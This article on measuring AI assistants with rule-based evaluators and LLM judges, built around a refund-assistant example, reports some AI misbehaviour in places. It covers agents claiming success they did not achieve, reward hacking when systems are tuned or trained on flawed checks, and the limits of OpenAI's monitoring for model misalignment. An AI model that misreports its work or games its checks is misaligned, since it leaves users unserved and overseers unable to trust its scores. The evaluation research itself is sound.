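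The judge had often noticed the problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed nearly all of the ordering defects under brand voice. The final pass or fail depended only on crashes and a few hard-coded checks, not on the judge's scores. The system missed the failures because of how the team had connected its parts, so a better judge model wouldn't have helped. When sensitivity is zero, the flagged share is the same whatever the true failure rate, so no statistical correction can recover that rate.

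Judges can also struggle to detect some failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when they have failed, as the refund assistant would if it announced a refund it never made. The strongest judge caught 13% of these failures when it flagged 10% of cases, while flagging at random would have caught 10%. A small model trained to detect these failures caught 72% at the same flag rate, though half of its flags were false.

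Rare failures that a judge misses in production are hard to count. In the shop's example, the judge misses 5 failures per 100,000 conversations, so a person would have to read about 20,000 unflagged conversations to find one. MagicSchool originally included real conversations in its tests but found true failures were too rare to affect the results.

AI laboratories have the same difficulty when they monitor their own models for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for the company's internal traffic, including probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model and an investigating agent. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. Earlier in the year, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often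 its monitoring missed misbehaviour in open-ended, real-world traffic.

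## What a rule-based evaluator guarantees and under which conditions

With a rule-based evaluator, the online shop can score its refund assistant without run-to-run noise or unannounced model updates in the evaluator. In the best case, only a change in the assistant can change the average score. Whether the team can attribute a change in score to the assistant depends on the rule's input and on what else changed between the periods being compared.

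### Five kinds of rule

A format or schema check tests the structure of an output. For the shop's refund record, the program parses the text as structured data, then checks each field and its type. Simpler versions search the text for a pattern. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a nightly test of a commercial coding assistant. One of its rules counts how often a pattern appears in the assistant's messages, and another runs an analyser that finds errors in code without executing it.

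Exact or tolerance matching compares an answer with a known correct one. The scorer in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) first extracts the final answer from the model's reply. It accepts a number within 0.0001 of the correct value, compares multiple-choice answers by letter, and converts true-or-false answers to "yes" or "no". If it can't extract an answer, it marks the reply wrong.

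If the output is a program, the evaluator can run it. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 coding tasks in which an agent edits a real software project to fix a reported problem. The evaluator then runs automated tests on the edited code.

A check of the final database state tests what the assistant did, regardless of what it wrote. When the conversation ends, the program searches the payment system for refunds on the order and passes the conversation if there is exactly one, for the right amount. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a check for a specific entry in a SQL database. Rules can also check for things that shouldn't be there, such as Podivilov and colleagues' rule that fails a run if the agent changed any file outside an allowed set.

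The final state doesn't show how the assistant got there. If it refunds the right customer without checking their identity, the database looks fine. A check of the action log covers the order and content of the tool calls. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. For example, G(search → F cite) means that at every point in the log (G), a search must eventually lead to a citation (F). Other rules require a particular call, particular arguments, or that every name in the final answer appeared in an earlier tool result. The overall score is:

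score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules / total weight of all rules)

Suppose the identity check and the refund limit each have a weight of 3 and the confirmation message has a weight of 1. An assistant whose only mistake is omitting the confirmation scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. As soon as the assistant attempts the refund, the program can check whether it verified the customer's identity first, but it can't establish that the confirmation is missing until the conversation ends.

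### The attribution argument

Rules like these cost almost nothing to run, so the shop can score all 2,000 conversations a day. Suppose 97% of them pass every rule on one Monday and 95% on a Monday a month later. The standard error of the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 2-point fall. The team can conclude that the assistant's behaviour has changed if three premises hold:

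- The same record always gets the same score.
- The rule is the same on both days.
- The requests on both days are comparable.

To see why these are enough, divide the requests into types, such as claims for broken goods and claims for late deliveries. Then:

average score = sum over all types of (share of requests of that type × average score of the assistant's records for that type)

If the requests are comparable, the shares stay steady, and a repeatable, unchanged rule gives the same record the same score every time. The average can then change only if the assistant produces different records.

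### Rules that read more than the record

A program that reads only a stored log will normally give that log the same score every time. The score may change if the program also reads data that can change. Suppose a rule compares each refund with the item's price in the shop's live catalogue. If the shop cuts the price of a kettle in March, a correct refund for that kettle from February will fail when the team scores it again. The shop can avoid this by storing the price in the log at the time of the refund.

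Executed tests are more exposed to variance because they produce new evidence during scoring, and a slow machine can turn a pass into a timeout. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-percentage-point gap between the best- and worst-resourced setups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Some of that gap may have arisen while the agents were working rather than during the final tests. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory to choose limits that don't affect the results.

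The shop can test repeatability by re-scoring last month's records and confirming that every score matches. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) ran a similar check on part of their test setup in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They replayed every recorded tool call in 10,881 runs and got the same outputs each time.

### Rules that change

Adeniji and colleagues also show how much revising a rule can change the results. They gave language models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong number 15% of the time. A program then checked each log for whether the model had used the wrong number in later steps. For one model, the first version of the program left 56 of 155 cases undecided. After the researchers improved the program and ran it on the same logs, 6 remained undecided.

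Correcting a test can have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking. The paper also points out that tests can drift when outside software changes. An update to a library that reads dates could change a rule's results even if nobody at the shop edits the rule.

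When a rule changes, the team can apply the new version to the old records and redraw the whole chart. This is exact and takes little compute if the rule only reads logs. With a commercial judge, the team often can't score new conversations with the old version, because the provider may have retired it. But re-scoring isn't enough if the correction also changes the agent's instructions, since the agent might have acted differently under the new ones.

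### Requests that aren't comparable

Suppose the refund assistant passes on 98% of simple claims and 88% of complicated ones. If 10% of the claims are complicated on the first Monday, the average pass rate is 97%. If a Christmas sale has raised their share to 30% by the second Monday, the average is 95%. A change in the customers' requests can therefore explain the whole 2-point fall. Comparing only the simple claims from the two Mondays would reveal this, provided that the log records which claims are simple.

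The same problem arose in *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 100 data-processing tasks. On average, 16 agents scored 71.7 on tasks written in English and 68.2 on tasks written in Chinese. The paper doesn't attribute the gap to language, because the two sets contained different tasks and one set may have been harder.

A comparison can also go wrong if the assistant's behaviour affects which group a conversation falls into. In the calculator experiment, every call had the same chance of returning a wrong number, so models that were struggling and made more calls received more wrong numbers. For one model, accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower in runs with a wrong number than in runs without one. When Adeniji and colleagues instead divided the runs by whether the first call returned a wrong number, which was random, the gap was 8.4 points. The shop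 would make the same mistake if it estimated the harm from payment errors by comparing conversations with and without one, because long, difficult conversations have more opportunities for an error.

Researchers can design requests to be comparable. Sun and colleagues wrote each of 1,000 questions in four versions that differed only in the surrounding context. GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% correctly with no added context and 86.1% with a misleading hint. Since the questions and correct answers were the same, the hints must have caused the drop. The shop can't control what customers ask, but it can send the assistant the same test requests every week.

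### Variation that remains

Variation in the responses can also make two average scores differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, temperature and agent software, running each ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Automated tests decided every result, yet the best and worst of a combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the runs more consistent.

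The variation is larger with fewer tasks. Podivilov and colleagues ran one agent five times on 32 test sessions. The coded checks gave the same result all five times for only 16 of the sessions, and the pass counts imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 6 percentage points in the pass rate. These checks were one of six equally weighted parts of the agent's overall score but accounted for 60.5% of the variance. LLM judges supplied the other five parts.

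The rule-based scores probably varied more than the judges' scores because the agent's work varied and the rules gave all-or-nothing scores, not because the rules were noisier. A small slip in the code can turn a pass into a fail under the rules, while a judge might lower its score only slightly. Some of the variation could also come from the tests, and running them twice on the same finished code would show how much.

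A real change in the score also doesn't show which part of the deployed system changed. Adeniji and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on a chemistry task. It scored 97% when they excluded the runs in which the server had mishandled its tool calls, but would have scored 52% if they had counted every run. If a fault like this began at the shop, customers would get worse service, but the team would be wrong to blame the model.

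### GroundEval

In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) applies the attribution argument to agents that answer questions using a company's records. Flynt argues that, because the scoring is deterministic, any change in score between model versions comes from the agent's behaviour and not from evaluator variance.

Each task has a machine-readable contract that specifies what the agent must check, which evidence it may use and what answer is correct. For example, the contract can exclude documents that a particular employee wasn't allowed to open or that were written after the date in the question. It doesn't prescribe a sequence of steps. The software drafts the contract from a recorded run of the agent and flags structural faults, such as an empty list of places to search. A person then reviews and corrects the draft, and the team can reuse the contract for later versions of the agent.

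Flynt states three properties of the scores:

- The answer score depends on the company's event log, documents and access policy, and not on another model's judgment.
- The same record of tool calls, scored under the same configuration, always gets the same score for how the agent found its evidence (the "trajectory score").
- The framework covers only failures in the use of evidence, such as searching too few places or opening forbidden documents. It doesn't cover style or persuasiveness.

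The first two properties make the scores repeatable, but the claim about "any change" is too strong. The same version of an agent can open different documents on two runs, and a reviewer who corrects a contract changes the rule.

The scores combine as follows, where v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls break the access and date rules:

score = (answer weight × answer score + trajectory weight × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

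For questions about whether something happened, the weights are 0.3 for the answer and 0.7 for the trajectory, because an agent shouldn't report that something is missing until it has looked in the right places. If half the calls break a rule, the score falls to a quarter of its value.

One question of this kind asked whether the company's wiki had a page from 2 March involving an employee called Jamie. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replied that it didn't. The page did exist, and the log shows that the agent never opened it. The answer score was 0 and the trajectory score was 0.273, so the combined score was 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191. Flynt then gave the question and the agent's reply to two LLM judges. Kimi-K2.6 scored the reply 0.9 and credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity on that date. ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85.

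This example shows how convincing an unsupported answer can look, but it doesn't compare rules and judges fairly. The judges saw neither the log nor the correct answer, so they couldn't have known that the page existed. The agent's answer was also wrong, and comparing it with the correct answer would have caught the error without the log. The same is true of the paper's two other worked examples, so none of the three shows a correct answer based on invalid evidence, the failure that Flynt emphasizes most.

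Elkoussy and Perez made a fairer comparison. They tested whether agents' answers about software projects were based on files the agents had read, and they gave the judge the full log. The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of runs, mainly because both rejected most answers. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. The rule's figure includes refusals, which pass automatically because they contain no names to check. These percentages imply that the rule rejected about 60% of the answers the judge accepted, which contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treated passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. Finding out which was right more often would require human labels.

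Flynt's evidence is also limited to 96 questions about one simulated company, answered by one model. On two of the three types of question, the agent's answers scored lower with access to the documents than without it. In one of the worked examples, the agent broke the access rules seven times, but the published score of 0.230 is what the formula gives with no penalty. Anyone can find such a mistake by redoing the arithmetic, which isn't possible with a language-model judge's score.

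The human review matters because a draft contract includes only the tools and documents that the recorded run used. If the run never accessed a relevant folder and the reviewer doesn't notice, the contract will omit that folder. Every later version of the agent can then skip it without losing points.

### DataClawEval

Meng and colleagues compared rules and judges on a larger scale. Their rules run inside an isolated copy of the database system and check the tables that each agent's code produces. Two judges scored each of Claude Opus 4.8's outputs three times, across all 100 tasks, using prompts that reproduced the rules' criteria and weights. The judges read the outputs but couldn't run anything. The table shows average scores out of 100, and its last row shows how much a single output's score typically varied.

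| | Rules | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 tasks | 74.3 | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| MySQL tasks | 85.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HiveSQL tasks | 65.0 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Standard deviation across three scorings | 0 | 6.35 | 1.99 |

The judges' scores were 8 to 10 points higher overall. The difference varied by task, so it may not cancel out when a team compares scores from two dates. Under the rules, the agent scored 20 points lower on HiveSQL than on MySQL, which are two ways of querying databases, but the gap was only 6 points under GLM and 9 under DeepSeek. If a company's work shifted from MySQL to HiveSQL, a dashboard using either judge would show less than half the fall measured by the rules.

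The judges' largest errors on individual outputs came from tasks that process continuous streams of data, where the result depends on timing. Both judges gave about 0.9 out of 1 to two outputs that the rules scored 0.17, and 0.17 to one that the rules scored 0.92. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled, so the judges' averages for these tasks were only 6 to 8 points too high.

All of this treats the rule scores as the truth, so a judge that disagrees with a rule is counted as wrong. There is some reason to trust the rules, because each one had to give full marks to the company's original code and less than full marks to a version that an expert had deliberately altered, and experts then audited every task. These checks are good evidence for the rules that score the tables of numbers, which usually account for 70% of the score. They are weaker evidence for the remaining 30%, which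 covers how the agent worked, including whether it explored the data enough before writing code. Someone had to decide how much exploration is enough, and a judge that disagrees with that decision isn't necessarily mistaken.

### Four conditions for relying on a rule

These cases suggest four questions for a team that is considering a rule:

- Can the program decide the property from recorded evidence? GroundEval can't check evidence that someone put in the agent's prompt beforehand, for example, because the log contains no tool call for it.
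- Does the team know the correct result? It can be a single value, such as the price of a kettle, or a limit that applies to every conversation.
- Is the checking environment frozen? This includes the rule's code, the software libraries and data it uses, and the time and memory available to any tests.
- Can the program recognise valid answers in all their forms? Meng and colleagues check the finished tables instead of the code for this reason, since many different programs can produce the same correct table.

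The table applies these questions to four properties of the refund assistant.

| Property | Recorded evidence | Known result | Frozen environment | All valid forms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The refund is $100 or less | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The refund matches the price paid | Yes | Yes | Only with a stored copy of the order | Yes |
| The message states the right amount | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: "$40", "40 dollars", "the full price" |
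| The message acknowledges the customer's frustration | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The team can sometimes change the answer from "no" to "yes" by changing the product instead of the rule. For example, if the software inserts the amount from the refund call into a fixed sentence in every confirmation, the program only has to recognise one form.

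## How a fixed rule can still misreport a trend

A rule can consistently give the same record the wrong score. If a new version of the assistant writes "40 dollars" instead of "$40", a rule that searches for "$40" will mark good messages as failures every time the team runs it. The score is repeatable but not valid, because it no longer measures what the team wants to know.

Like a judge, a rule can fail good outputs and pass bad ones. If both error rates stay constant, the measured pass rate still moves in the right direction, but by less than the true rate. For example, if a rule fails 14% of good outputs and passes no bad ones, a true fall from 90% to 80% is measured as a fall from 77.4% to 68.8%. A change in the error rates can produce a false trend. If the rule starts failing 20% of good outputs while the true pass rate stays at 90%, the measured rate drops from 77.4% to 72.0%.

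### Format changes and the ChatGPT dispute

In the best-known case, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. In one experiment, the researchers gave each version 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and sent the replies unedited to the site's automatic tests. The share of GPT-4's replies that were "directly executable", meaning that they were valid Python and passed the tests, fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version.

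The June version had started to put formatting marks before and after its code. On a web page, these marks display the code in a neat box, but Python can't run a file that contains them. Chen and colleagues also tested the same replies after removing everything that wasn't code:

| Model | March, as written | June, as written | March, code only | June, code only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
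| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

The rule was the same in both months, but its false-flag rate changed with the model. GPT-4's score under the rule fell by 42 points, while the code itself had improved by 18 points. With only 50 problems, some of that improvement could be due to chance. Chance can't explain the 60-point gap between GPT-4's two June scores, because both scores come from the same replies.

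In *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, a reply to the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that people had confused capability (what a model can do) with behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt). They found no evidence of lost capability, and pointed out that output meant to be helpful had counted against the newer model. They also objected that the study hadn't checked whether the code was correct. That criticism doesn't apply to the study's later version, which defines "directly executable" as passing the tests and includes the code-only results.

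The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Chen and colleagues still count the added marks as a problem because the prompt asked for code only, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that such changes can break products built on a model. The right figure is 10% for a company whose software runs the replies directly, but 70% is closer for a programmer who copies only the code from the reply. The rule combined correct code and correct format in one number, so readers couldn't tell from that number alone which had changed.

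Very small differences in output can also make a fixed rule misreport a trend. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, its compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalised the first letter, though it still used the brackets.

A format change can also make a score rise. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the score of an agent running on GPT-4 rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer but didn't write it in the format the agent's software expected, so the software returned an error. Chen and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the rise, but they didn't measure how much it contributed.

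### How often rules reject correct answers

The best measurements of this error come from mathematics, where developers train models by rewarding answers that a program accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 answers and used GPT-4o to label which ones matched the reference answer. Its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. They tested three popular rule-based verifiers on the answers from one strong model. More than 99% of the answers each verifier accepted were correct, but the verifiers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, 78% on a harder problem set and less than 60% on general science questions.

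The false-flag rate also rose as models improved. One verifier recognised 92% of the correct answers from two models that reason at length, a smaller share than for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match. The rising rate makes progress look smaller than it is. Suppose an old model solves 60 problems out of 100 and the rule recognises 58 of the answers, while a new model solves 80 and the rule recognises 70. The chart would show a gain of 12 points when the real gain is 20.

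*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. In another, researchers found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. These figures aren't comparable because the first is a share of correct answers and the second is a share of rejected answers.

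In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoided the need for labels by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection must be an error. Xin tested four verifiers, two of which were the Math-Verify library with different settings. Each result covers only the forms the verifier is supposed to handle.

| Verifier | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
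| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text clean-up and comparison | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Text, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures when the library read LaTeX, the standard notation for typing formulas. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the table doesn't show how many points a model would lose on a test.

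The share of answers that a fixed rule misses can differ greatly even between closely related models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, on a set of school science questions, a pattern-matching parser failed to find any answer in 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model but found one in every reply from the next size up. If a team replaced the smaller model with the larger one, most of the jump in its score could come from the parser. An audit of cybersecurity tests, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), found a model that scored 0.3% when its answer had to match the reference exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

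Fixed rules can also misgrade newer agents. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. The grader penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some instructions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model less restrictive agent software, it scored 95%. Because the software changed too, the 53-point rise doesn't measure the effect of the grading errors alone. The penalty for rounding would cancel out in a comparison of two agents only if both rounded their results in the same way.

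### Rules that cover only part of the job

The ChatGPT study also tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, but the first version of the test used 500 numbers that were all prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 2%, according to the headline of Confino's 2023 article in *Fortune*. Kapoor and Narayanan tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so a change in the model's usual guess had looked like the loss of a skill.

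Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and reported a smaller fall, from 84.0% to 51.1%. That still conflicts with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that all the versions were equally bad. The choice of numbers probably explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues drew from all non-primes in the range, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan left out every number with a factor below 30. More than half of the non-primes in the range are even, and a model can reject those from the last digit.

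The refund assistant's rules are one-sided in a similar way. They test whether the record is in the right format, whether the assistant did the identity check and whether it kept to the $100 limit. If an update makes the assistant refuse many valid claims, it will issue fewer refunds and have fewer chances to break the last two rules. The pass rate could rise while customers get worse service. Anthropic had a related difficulty when it tested web search, because a test that only checks whether the model searches when it should can favour a model that searches for almost everything. The shop therefore also needs a rule that fails a conversation when a valid claim doesn't lead to a refund.

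A rule with incomplete coverage distorts a trend only when the qualities it ignores change, because the chart shows none of that change. If the rule checks only amounts, for example, the chart will stay flat while the assistant's explanations become steadily more confusing.

Sometimes the rule covers a requirement, but the conversations don't test it. *TRACE BENCH* (2026), a test of how well models play assigned characters, examined published conversations from an earlier test and found that only 73.74% of the characters' key requirements came up. Coverage rose to 99.91% when a simulated user steered the conversation towards the missing requirements. A perfect score on the shop's identity checks means little if there were only three refunds that week. The shop can't steer its customers, but it can show next to each pass rate how many conversations the rule applied to.

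Tests of computer code often have gaps too, and they usually err by accepting bad code. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests. The largest drop in measured success ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs, however. On another set of problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that stricter tests rejected, but inspection found that only about half of these accepted programs were wrong.

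A rule can even penalise better behaviour. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, in which agents were told to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that followed the instructions failed, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. An update that made an agent better at following instructions would therefore lower its measured ability. In another test, Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution.

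### Changes and defects in the test environment

Errors from the environment barely affect a trend if they occur at the same rate in every period, as when 2% of the shop's checks time out every month. They can distort the trend if that rate changes. For example, timeouts might increase each December because the payment system slows down, or increase with a new version of the assistant because it takes more steps.

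A defect that never changes can still distort a comparison between models. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, published by the monitoring company Arize, describes an example from a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic. Buleandra was testing how well models analyze data by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A newer model beat its predecessor by nine points, and he was about to report the gain to Anthropic's researchers. He then read the transcripts and noticed that the newer model habitually added a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows a query returns, and that this happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After he fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

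The article doesn't identify the defect or report how many of the nine points remained. The software may have failed on very large results, which a capped query would never produce. The defect was there for both models, but only the older one ran into it often. Checking that the test software hadn't changed between the two runs would not have revealed it.

Work left over from earlier runs can also give an agent an unfair advantage. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude found such work by looking through the project's version history. A test may also score the wrong model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safety filters stopped some prompts from reaching Claude Fable 5 during independent tests in 2026. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead. One of the apps recorded the switch as a separate event in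 its log, so a program that read only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

### Systems tuned to the rule

When a team uses a rule's score to improve the system, the score tends to rise faster than quality. Suppose the shop requires every confirmation to state an amount, and the team edits the assistant's instructions until nearly all messages pass. The assistant may then end every conversation with an amount, even when the payment failed. This can happen without any dishonest edits, since trying twenty versions of the instructions and keeping the one with the highest score favours versions that exploit the rule's gaps. Each round of tuning can widen the gap between score and quality, so the rule's error doesn't stay constant.

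Training a model on the rule's verdicts is a stronger version of the same process. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a model to write code by rewarding it for passing tests that some incorrect programs could also pass. Its score on those tests rose by 8.37 points, but its accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.20. In another, researchers used a program to check a model's labels for a set of examples, taking correct labels as evidence that the model had worked out the rule that determined them. Trained models often listed the labels one by one instead of giving a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

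Rules that check an indirect sign of quality, such as whether a reply includes an amount, are easier to exploit than a strict comparison with a known answer, which accepts few wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained a model with a rule-based mathematics verifier and found that its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. By contrast, a language model specially trained as a verifier began to accept single symbols such as "{" and long stretches of gibberish. The shop can detect tuning by keeping a second set of checks that nobody uses to improve the assistant. If the first score climbs and the second doesn't, the team has probably tuned the assistant to the rule.

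### Recording failures to parse

The program needs a third result, "no verdict", in addition to pass and fail, to distinguish a format change from a change in quality. Here is an invented example with 2,000 conversations in each month.

| Month | Pass | Fail | No verdict | Pass rate, no verdict counted as failure | Pass rate, no verdict left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 1,880 | 100 | 20 | 94.0% | 94.9% |
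| June | 1,800 | 100 | 100 | 90.0% | 94.7% |

The first pass rate falls by four points and the second hardly changes. Neither is right in general, because the 80 additional unreadable outputs could be good replies in a new format or broken ones, and someone has to read a few to find out. The team knows to check these outputs because it can see that their number rose from 20 to 100, which a single pass rate would not show.

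Researchers handle unreadable answers in different ways. Sun and colleagues mark them wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out, which hardly matters there because 99.9% of about 102,000 results had a valid score. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also leaves them out, after a manual check of 500 replies in which the parser succeeded 98.7% of the time. The failures included contradictory answers and endless repetition, and the paper argues that excluding them is reasonable because the model is at fault, not the parser. For a monitor, that is a reason to count them as failures, since endless repetition is a bad reply for a customer to receive.

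Arize recommends the same separation for faults in the environment. A timeout, an expired password, out-of-date data and a poor decision by the agent should each have a separate label. Otherwise, the score mixes the agent's quality with the reliability of its environment.

### Enforcing the format

The team can prevent many parsing errors by setting the assistant's output format in advance. With structured output, the software that runs the model allows only text that fits a given template, such as a record with an order number and an amount. The rule then reads the amount from its field instead of searching a sentence for it.

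The scorer in *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition based on linguistics puzzles, compares answers by position, so one missing line can cause all the later answers to be marked wrong. Simple repairs to the format raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Similar repairs made almost no difference to the scores of the competitors' own systems, which already had to produce the right format.

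Structured output guarantees an answer's format but not its content, so the amount in the field can still be wrong. Introducing structured output also changes the monitored system, so the team should run the old and new versions on the same requests before combining their scores into one trend line.

### Versioning the rule and re-scoring stored outputs

Every score should come with a record of the rule that produced it. Xin recommends reporting the verifier's name, version, settings for extracting answers, and runtime (the supporting software it runs on). A version number alone isn't enough. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found only trivial differences between two versions of Math-Verify, whereas Xin's two configurations of that library disagreed about half the time.

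GPT-3.5's results in the ChatGPT study show why a team has to re-score old outputs after changing a rule. If a team had used the original rule in March and the code-only rule in June, its reported score would have risen from 22% to 48%. Under the code-only rule in both months, the score rises from 46% to 48%, so the new rule would have accounted for 24 points of the apparent 26-point improvement.

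Re-scoring requires the complete original outputs. If the shop keeps only the amounts its parser extracted, it can't apply a better parser later. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) deliberately counted unreadable answers as wrong, because following the requested format is part of the task, and found that models ranked differently in Korean and English. As a check, it repeated the Korean evaluation with a better parser and concluded that parsing errors were unlikely to explain most of the difference.

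The team should also read a sample of the verdicts that changed, including those that went from fail to pass, because loosening a rule can make it pass wrong answers. One of Xin's verifiers allows for rounding by accepting any number within 0.01% of the correct one. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, though it rejected all such answers below that threshold.

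## Telling a change in the judge from a change in the system

A team can check a new version of an LLM judge as it would a rewritten rule, by running the old and new versions on the same stored outputs. The team has to know that the judge has changed and still be able to run the old version. If the provider doesn't announce the change, the team has to detect it first.

### Scoring one set of outputs with both versions

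Suppose the online shop's average was 3.9 on Monday with the old judge and 3.7 on Friday with a new one. Before the provider retires the old version, the shop uses it to score Friday's conversations too, and gets 3.9. The fall on the dashboard then splits into two parts:

change in average = (Friday − Monday, both with the old judge) + (new judge − old judge, both on Friday's conversations)

The first part is 3.9 − 3.9 = 0 and the second is 3.7 − 3.9 = −0.2, so the whole fall came from the judge. Because both versions score the same conversations, a few hundred can be enough to detect quite a small shift. The shop should pick them at random. If it picks conversations that the old judge scored low, some of those scores were low only because of noise, and a second scoring will come out higher even if the judge hasn't changed.

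This comparison shows how much the versions differ, but not which one is closer to human reviewers. In *Evaluating AI Agents*, a post on a Microsoft blog, kaiqi (2026) compared human experts' verdicts with those of two versions of an evaluator that checks whether an agent understood and fulfilled a request. Agreement with the experts rose from 66.0% to 75.7%. Precision rose from 61.6% to 90.5%, while recall, the share of the experts' positive verdicts that the evaluator reproduced, fell from 83.3% to 62.2%. These figures imply that the new version gave a positive verdict only about half as often. If a team had switched to it partway through charting the rate of positive verdicts, the line would have dropped even though the agent was the same and the evaluator was better. In a later *Evaluating AI Agents* post on the same blog, jamesasher (2026) advises teams to finish adjusting the judge's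 prompt before they start measuring, and then to leave it unchanged.

### What an average shift can hide

An upgrade can also change a judge in ways its average score doesn't show. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score machine-learning research proposals. They used 48 selected proposals, some clearly sound or clearly flawed, and a larger pool of 220 or 300. The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. Its last two columns show how much of the top 30% of proposals changed with the new version, and how much of that exceeded the change from re-running one version.

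| Upgrade | Shift, selected proposals | Shift, larger pool | Top 30% replaced | Beyond re-run noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, so its average is the wrong thing to look at. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. But its scores no longer reflected those observations. With such a judge, the shop's chart would stay almost flat even if the assistant got worse. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores.

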